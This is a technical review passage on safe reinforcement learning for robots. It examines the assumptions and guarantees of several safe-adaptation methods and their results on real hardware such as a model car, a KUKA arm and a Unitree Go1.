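In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the test task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that one cautious policy is safe for all of them with some margin. They do not need the equations. If the tasks were driving on snow, ice or dry tarmac, one such policy would be to always drive slowly enough for ice.

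During training, the algorithm samples tasks until nearly every task in the distribution is close to one it has stored. It learns a good policy for each stored task, along with the cautious policy. On the new task, it proceeds as follows:

1. It picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate.
2. It starts by running only the cautious policy and compares the average reward and constraint values with its predictions.
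3. If they agree, it begins to run the candidate in a small share α of the episodes.
4. It raises α in stages as long as the results continue to match the predictions, until the candidate runs in almost every episode.
5. If the results differ by more than chance and training error can explain, it discards the candidate and returns to step 1.

Ni and Kamgarpour call this safe exploration because, with high probability, every policy used on the new task satisfies the constraint. However, the constraint applies to an expected total, and the policy in steps 3 and 4 is a random choice between the cautious policy and the candidate, made at the start of an episode.

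Suppose each step scores between −1 (unsafe) and 1 (safe), and each counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. The total lies between −10 and 10, and the constraint requires an average of at least 0. If the cautious policy averages 2, the algorithm's formula sets the first α to about 1/11. Even if the candidate scores −1 at every step, the mixture averages (10/11) × 2 − (1/11) × 10, or about 0.9. It therefore counts as safe, although one episode in eleven is unsafe from start to finish. For a robot near a patient, this definition would be far too weak unless the score for each kind of harm were set with such episodes in mind.

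The amount of experience needed on the new task grows in proportion to

N / (m² × ε² × (1 − γ)⁵)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here m is the safety margin of the cautious policy, ε is the permitted shortfall from the best reward, and γ is the discount factor. N is the number of tasks needed to have one close to nearly every task in the distribution. "Close" becomes stricter as m or ε shrinks, so N grows too. Ni and Kamgarpour also construct problems in which every algorithm needs this much experience, so no method can do better in all cases.

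Pre-training therefore helps most when the tasks are concentrated around a few typical ones. If tasks must be within a tenth of each parameter's range of one another, covering one uniformly distributed parameter takes about 10 stored tasks, and covering five takes about 100,000. Ni and Kamgarpour note that the training phase offers little benefit for a uniform distribution over many parameters. Many adaptation tests draw their parameters this way because independent uniform ranges are easy to set up.

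The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 2, neighbouring tasks can be at most about 0.0013 apart, on a scale where 1 means completely different transitions. In a simulator without noise, the same push moves a 60-centimetre pole and a 60.1-centimetre pole to slightly different states, which counts as a distance of 1. A stored pole would then cover only poles of exactly the same length. The theory suits noisy systems or coarse grids better. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a 7-by-7 grid and report that it learned more efficiently than three other safe methods.

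### A bound that depends on prediction errors

The shield of Kwon and colleagues has a theorem of its own. An action passes the shield's check if its predicted clearance from hazards exceeds twice the margin Γ, and it cannot cause a violation if the prediction error is no larger than Γ. Let d be the probability that the error exceeds Γ, and e the long-run share of steps at which no action passes the check. At those steps the theorem assumes the worst, a certain violation. The average cost rate is therefore at most

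(1 − e) × d + e = d + e × (1 − d)

With d = 0.02 and e = 0.05, this is 6.9 per cent.

The theorem allows e to be anything from 0 to 1. A smaller d does not necessarily lower the bound, because it widens the margin, which makes the shield reject more actions and can raise e. If cutting d to 0.01 raised e to 0.10, the bound would rise to 10.9 per cent. In the revised experiments, the shield ran its full check at 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the robot and task. If none of those checks had found a safe action, the bound would have been between 9 and 30 per cent. Getting a tighter figure requires counting the steps at which every candidate failed.

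The value of d comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a margin for the next one. With 100 past errors and d = 0.02, the margin is the 99th smallest error. The new error exceeds it only if it is one of the two largest of all 101. If every rank is equally likely, the probability of this is 2/101, or just under 2 per cent. The method requires no formula for the noise, but the errors must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

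Errors within an episode are rarely exchangeable. A robot that speeds up enters situations that are harder to predict, so its later errors tend to be larger. Kwon and colleagues therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin when errors exceed it too often and narrows it when they rarely do. Over a long run, this keeps the share of errors above the margin close to 2 per cent.

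The theorem assumes that the probability of an error above the margin is at most 2 per cent at every step, which is a stronger condition than an overall share of 2 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, that share allows 20 such errors. If the robot spends 100 of those steps near a hazard and all 20 errors occur there, its predictions fail at 20 per cent of the steps where they matter. Errors could realistically cluster there because a robot brakes and turns hardest near hazards.

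Long-run coverage is nearly enough if only the average cost matters. Every violation requires either an error above the margin or a step without a safe action, so the long-run rate is at most d + e, which is 7 per cent instead of 6.9. The larger problem is that this bound applies over many steps with the same physics, whereas the test draws new physics for every episode. The shield runs without the margin for the first 100 steps. If nothing is known about those steps, the bound for a 1,000-step episode rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.069, or about 16 per cent.

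### Safety that depends on what the learner knows

A definition of safety can include what the learner knows. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) define an information state, which combines the physical state with the learner's belief about which task it faces. They then calculate the highest possible probability of never entering an unsafe state from a given information state.

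Suppose the cart's motor is equally likely to be wired correctly or backwards, and that at the edge of the rail the cart has to push inwards at once or lose the pole. The probability of staying safe there is 50 per cent if the learner has not yet identified the wiring, and 100 per cent if it has. Near the centre, the probability is 100 per cent in both cases, because there is room for a test push. A safety filter that reads only the position and speed cannot distinguish the two cases at the edge.

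Li and colleagues prove that the highest safety probability V satisfies a recursive equation:

V(state, belief) = safe now × highest average of V(next state, updated belief)

"Safe now" is 1 or 0, "highest" is over the possible actions, and the average is over what the learner may observe next. The equation includes the value of the information a test push produces, so a learner that maximises V will explore while it is safe to do so.

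Repeated updates with this equation may not settle on a single answer. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount, which is equivalent to giving the episode a small chance of ending at random after each step. They prove that the updates then converge, but the discount gives less weight to distant dangers. With a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step, a policy that is certain to fail at step 500 still has a safety value of 99.3 per cent, because the episode will probably have ended by then.

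The proofs assume a finite number of tasks, states and actions. They also assume that the task stays fixed during an episode and that the belief is updated exactly, using Bayes' rule and a known prior. In the practical version, neural networks estimate both the belief and the safety values. Li and colleagues report good results for it on widely used meta-reinforcement learning benchmarks. The theorems do not bound the networks' errors, so the evidence for this version is experimental.

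Bayesian updating also cannot give any probability to a value that the prior rules out. If the prior covers only pole lengths from 0.4 to 0.8 metres, a length of 1 metre keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence, because each update multiplies the previous probability. For values the prior covers, the safety probability is an average over tasks, so it can be high even if the policy always fails on a rare task.

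### Which new values do the proofs cover?

| Proof | Condition on the new value | Quantity with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | It lies in the set the engineer stated | Probability of any violation |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | It is a new draw from the training distribution | Expected total of the constraint signal |
| Kwon and colleagues | It keeps prediction errors within the margin often enough | Long-run average cost |
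| Li and colleagues | It is a new draw from the prior distribution | Probability of any violation, averaged over tasks |

For a learner trained on poles of 0.4 to 0.8 metres, a new 0.63-metre pole is a draw from the training distribution, even if that exact length never came up in training. A 2.5-metre pole is outside that distribution, so the results of Ni and Kamgarpour and of Li and colleagues do not apply to it. Kwon and colleagues also state their theorem for draws from the training distribution, but their proof uses only the condition on prediction errors. The same bound would therefore hold for the 2.5-metre pole if the prediction errors met that condition, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that they would.

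A shield like Feng and colleagues' could cover the 2.5-metre pole without training on it if the engineer included that length in the stated set and could complete the proof. None of the four proofs gives an unconditional guarantee for a value outside both the stated set and the distribution.

The engineer can widen the stated set, but the shield then has to be more cautious until it has collected data. In the train example, a limit of 0.5 on the push gives an initial stopping distance of 400 metres, and a limit of 0.9 gives 2,000 metres. With a limit of 1.0, the worst slope cancels the brakes completely, so the shield cannot guarantee a stop at any distance.

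## Do results from simulation hold on real robots?

A real robot's mass and friction may fall within the ranges used in training, but its tyres, motors and sensors also behave in ways that the simulator leaves out. Only a few studies have tested safe adaptation on real robots. In several of them, policies trained to be safe in simulation exceeded their safety limits on the real robot, and did better after researchers retrained them on real data or made them more cautious.

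### A model car with a chair in tow

Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) tested SafeDPA, the system introduced in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, on a 1/10-scale car. The car had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle in the middle of the floor. In some trials it dragged a cardboard box or a chair, neither of which it had towed before.

SafeDPA predicts the car's motion with the equation

next state = f(x, e) + g(x, e) × a

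where x is the state, a is the action, and e is the environment configuration, such as friction or payload. In the car's simulator, e was a random drag force. Training and deployment have five steps:

1. In simulation, an agent acts at random while e changes at every time step. A network called the environment encoder compresses e into a short list of numbers, z, and two other networks learn f and g with z as an input. All three train together to predict the next state.
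2. Xiao and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a policy that takes x and z as inputs.
3. The real car cannot observe e, so another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the most recent states and actions.
4. Xiao and colleagues fine-tune f, g and the adaptation module on a small amount of real driving.
5. On the car, a safety filter checks every action of the policy.

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), an earlier method, trains the encoder together with the policy. Xiao and colleagues found that an encoder trained this way keeps too little information to predict the car's motion accurately, so they trained theirs on prediction alone.

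For the fine-tuning, the car drove in circles on a clear floor, with nothing attached to the car. This produced about 20,000 transitions, 0.1 per cent as many as the simulator's 20 million, in about 17 minutes of driving at 20 control steps per second.

### The filter and its margin

The filter uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. It picks the allowed action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

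predicted h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(x) + ε

The number η, between 0 and 1, limits how fast the car may approach the edge, and ε is a margin for prediction errors. Suppose h is the distance to the edge, currently 1 metre, with η = 0.1 and ε = 2 centimetres. The predicted distance after the next step must then be at least 92 centimetres. If the prediction is wrong by less than 2 centimetres, the true distance will be more than 90 centimetres. As long as errors stay within this margin, the distance shrinks by at most a tenth per step, so the car never crosses the edge.

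The theorem assumes that the errors in f, g and z stay below fixed bounds ε_f, ε_g and ε_z for every state, action and environment. It also assumes that f and g, both real and learned, respond to their inputs no more steeply than known rates L. The car then stays safe if

ε > ε_f × P + ε_g × A × P + ε_z × (L_f + L_f′) + ε_z × A × (L_g + L_g′)

A is the size of the largest action, the primes mark the learned functions, and P is the sum of the weights that h gives to the parts of the state. As printed, the formula for the margin can make it too small, because weights with opposite signs can cancel in P. The theorem also subtracts ε in the safety condition, while the filter adds it. Adding it is correct, because subtracting the margin would let the car get closer to the edge. The argument also requires that at every step some allowed action meets the condition, but a fast car near the obstacle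 may have no such action.

The bounded-error assumption may not hold when the car tows a new chair. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating ε from the fine-tuning data and acknowledge that exact bounds are hard to obtain. But those data came from an unloaded car driving in circles, so they provide little information about the errors when the car tows a chair. The evidence for safety with the chair therefore comes from the trials.

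### How safe was the car?

The table gives the safety rates. The last column is RMA trained with a penalty for collisions, without a filter or fine-tuning.

| Load | SafeDPA | SafeDPA without fine-tuning | RMA with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Chair | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

SafeDPA averages 0.88 and RMA 0.33, so SafeDPA's average is 2.65 times as high, an increase of 165 per cent. Xiao and colleagues claim a 300 per cent increase under unseen disturbances, or four times the rate. The chair result matches this, but the increase for the box is 80 per cent. They also describe SafeDPA as three times as safe on average, which is close to the mean of the three ratios (1.8, 4 and 3).

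Xiao and colleagues do not give the number of trials or define "safety rate". Most of the rates would fit 20 trials per condition, but a share of trials can round to 0.34 only with at least 29. The rate could instead be a share of time steps. The difference between 0.75 and 0.25 would be convincing with 20 trials each, but with four it would mean only three safe runs against one. RMA had a success rate of 1.00 with every load, so "success" must include runs that broke the safety constraint. A fourth load, a heavier chair, has no published rates.

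SafeDPA was least safe when the car carried no load, even though it had been fine-tuned on the unloaded car. Xiao and colleagues do not explain why. A load may make the car safer by slowing it, which gives the filter more time to respond.

The middle column gives the clearest evidence of a gap between simulation and the real car. With no load there is no extra drag to identify, yet the safety rate without fine-tuning was only 0.34, probably because of other differences between the simulator and the car. For example, the simulation-trained model overestimated how far the car would travel. Fine-tuning made predictions about ten times as accurate on a mixture of real drives with and without loads. It also raised the safety rate with the chair from 0.45 to 1.00, which makes sense if much of the error was the same for every load.

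### An arm that keeps learning

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* presents SCDA, a method in which a policy trained in simulation continues to learn on a KUKA robot arm, whereas SafeDPA's networks stop learning before the safety trials begin. The simulation randomises joint stiffness and damping between 10 and 1,000 and adds up to 20 per cent noise to the observations. On the robot, the cost limit drops to a tenth of its earlier value. Updates there lower the cost when it is too high and raise the reward when the cost is comfortably low. SCDA also penalises weight changes, as in elastic weight consolidation, to preserve what the policy learned in simulation.

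In the first task, the arm used two joints to reach four targets and hold its position. A violation occurred when a joint reached its permitted rotation limit, and it ended the episode. The arm practised one target at a time for 100 episodes of up to 10 seconds, so a full run took up to 67 minutes of movement. The experimenters repeated it with five seeds and compared SCDA with four alternatives:

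- The original policy, without further learning, still reached the joint limits on some targets.
- Learning from reward alone, with or without the penalty on weight changes, raised the reward slightly at first. The arm then sped up, overshot the targets and hit its joint limits, and it did not recover.
- Learning with the cost limit but without the penalty on weight changes adapted quickly to the current target and got worse at the others.
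- SCDA adapted more slowly but kept most of its skill on the other targets. Only SCDA improved on the original policy across all four targets, measured by reward and cost combined.

Some of the added safety came from moving more slowly or staying away from a target near a joint limit, which reduced the reward. The robot was the same throughout, so the test of forgetting involved no change in physics, as in SafeAdapt's grid worlds.

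The trials do test conditions away from the centre of the training range. The experimenters built a more realistic simulator by matching the real arm's torques, which gave a stiffness of 10 and a damping of 20. Both are at or near the bottom of the pre-training range. SCDA assumes that the real conditions lie in that range and cannot detect when they don't.

In a second task, the arm had to grasp a 5-centimetre box without hitting its stand. After 100 practice episodes with the box in one place, the success rate on the real robot rose from 20 to 60 per cent, and the average cost fell from 0.1 per step to zero. All the success rates are multiples of 20 per cent, which would fit one scored attempt per seed. If so, the number of successful grasps rose from one in five to three in five.

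### Safe in simulation, unsafe on the robot

Domain randomisation is the usual way to prepare a policy for a real robot. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it keeps the policy within its cost limit on two real robots. One was a remote-controlled race car that had to avoid obstacles, and the other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to keep its joints out of the outer quarter of their range. Each policy trained only in simulation and then had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots.

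As and colleagues prove a bound that helps to explain this:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + (γ × L / (1 − γ)) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, L is how steeply future cost changes with the state, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the mismatch is multiplied by 99 × L, so even a small mismatch at each step can matter.

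Nobody can measure the mismatch before the robot runs. SPiDR therefore estimates it from the disagreement between n simulators with different parameter values, and adds a penalty to the cost during training:

penalised cost = cost + λ × (variance of the n predicted next states)

If three simulators predict speeds of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the variance is 0.027, and λ = 45 adds 1.2 to the cost. The policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators' predictions differ. On both robots, SPiDR stayed within the limit. On the car it also earned more reward, because the policy from ordinary randomisation drove too fast and overshot the goal.

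The penalty can miss errors that all the simulators share. If every simulator leaves out tyre slip, for example, they can all make the same wrong prediction. The proof deals with this by assuming that the real dynamics are close to the average of the randomised simulators, but adding more simulators does not remove the error from any remaining gap between the two. Wider randomisation may not help either. In a separate simulated test, As and colleagues trained on a car model without tyre forces and tested on one with them. They found that domain randomisation still produced unsafe policies after they widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

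As and colleagues describe the transfer as "zero-shot", meaning that the policy learns nothing from the real robot. But they choose λ by deploying with a large value on the robot and reducing it until the cost is close to the limit, so only the first deployment is fully zero-shot. The final scores come from the same robots they used to choose λ.

A method's results in simulation also did not reliably predict how it would compare with other methods on hardware. RAMU, Queeney and Benosman's robust method, performed about as well as SPiDR on simulated walking and cart-pole tasks. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. As and colleagues think this is mainly because RAMU trains in a single nominal simulator, and they suggest combining it with domain randomisation.

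A filter can also reduce violations without retraining the policy. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports that a safe reinforcement learning policy on a Unitree H1 humanoid broke its constraints 10.04 times per second. A barrier-function filter on joint positions, speeds, torques and collisions cut this to 0.80 per second, which is still 48 violations per minute. The same filter eliminated violations on a Kinova arm.

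### What hardware adds

Some effects are hard to simulate. For a full-size race car, these include control delays, sensor errors, engine behaviour, weather and tyre variation, according to *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (Remonda, Xi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pre-trained a prediction model on simulated driving, then gradually mixed in real driving until it made up half of each training batch. After less than an hour on the real car, the system could complete an oval course. They measured safety by counting stalls and departures from the track, without a cost limit. They varied surface grip in simulation, where they could set it.

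Delays also make it harder to tell whether a policy has adapted to unseen parameters. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a small race car at 60 steps per second, with delays in both its controls and its motion-capture system. They gave the policy the five most recent measurements, which partly made up for the delays. Because memory can help with delays as well as with identifying parameters, outperforming a policy without memory is weaker evidence of adaptation on such a car.

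This method trains several prediction models and requires the policy to meet the cost limit under each one. Over three seeds, the car improved while staying within its limit, whereas a version that used only the models' average estimate had higher costs. The method started from recordings of real driving, so it did not have to transfer from simulation to a real car. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), also needs a cautious starting policy, but that policy can come from a simulator.

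Wear and temperature change a robot over time. If an experimenter runs all the trials of one method before starting the next, the second method is tested on a robot that has changed slightly. Alternating trials between the methods avoids this.

### What hardware takes away

Few trials are run on real robots. If a fixed policy completes five runs without failing, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 45 per cent. Vignola and colleagues note that their method requires someone to reset the car by hand after each episode.

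On a real robot, the true parameter values are usually unknown, so there is no oracle to compare with and no direct way to check the learner's estimate. It may also be unclear whether a test is interpolation or extrapolation. For example, the chair was a new object for SafeDPA's car, but its main effect was probably drag, which the simulator had varied in training. Xiao and colleagues could have measured the chair's pull with a spring balance and compared it with the simulated range, though a single measurement of drag would miss the chair's swinging from side to side.

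Testing a dense grid of parameter settings on a real robot is also impractical, because each setting requires a physical change to the robot or its surroundings. Xiao and colleagues tested four loads, compared with the 125 settings in a three-parameter grid.

Testing in a second, more realistic simulator avoids some of these problems, since the experimenter can run thousands of episodes with known parameters. For the race car, the simulated test with tyre forces revealed the same problem with domain randomisation as the real trials. SCDA improved the KUKA arm's grasping both in the realistic simulator and on the robot, although the final success rate was 40 per cent in the simulator and 60 per cent on the robot. But a second simulator can only reveal problems caused by effects that its designers included.
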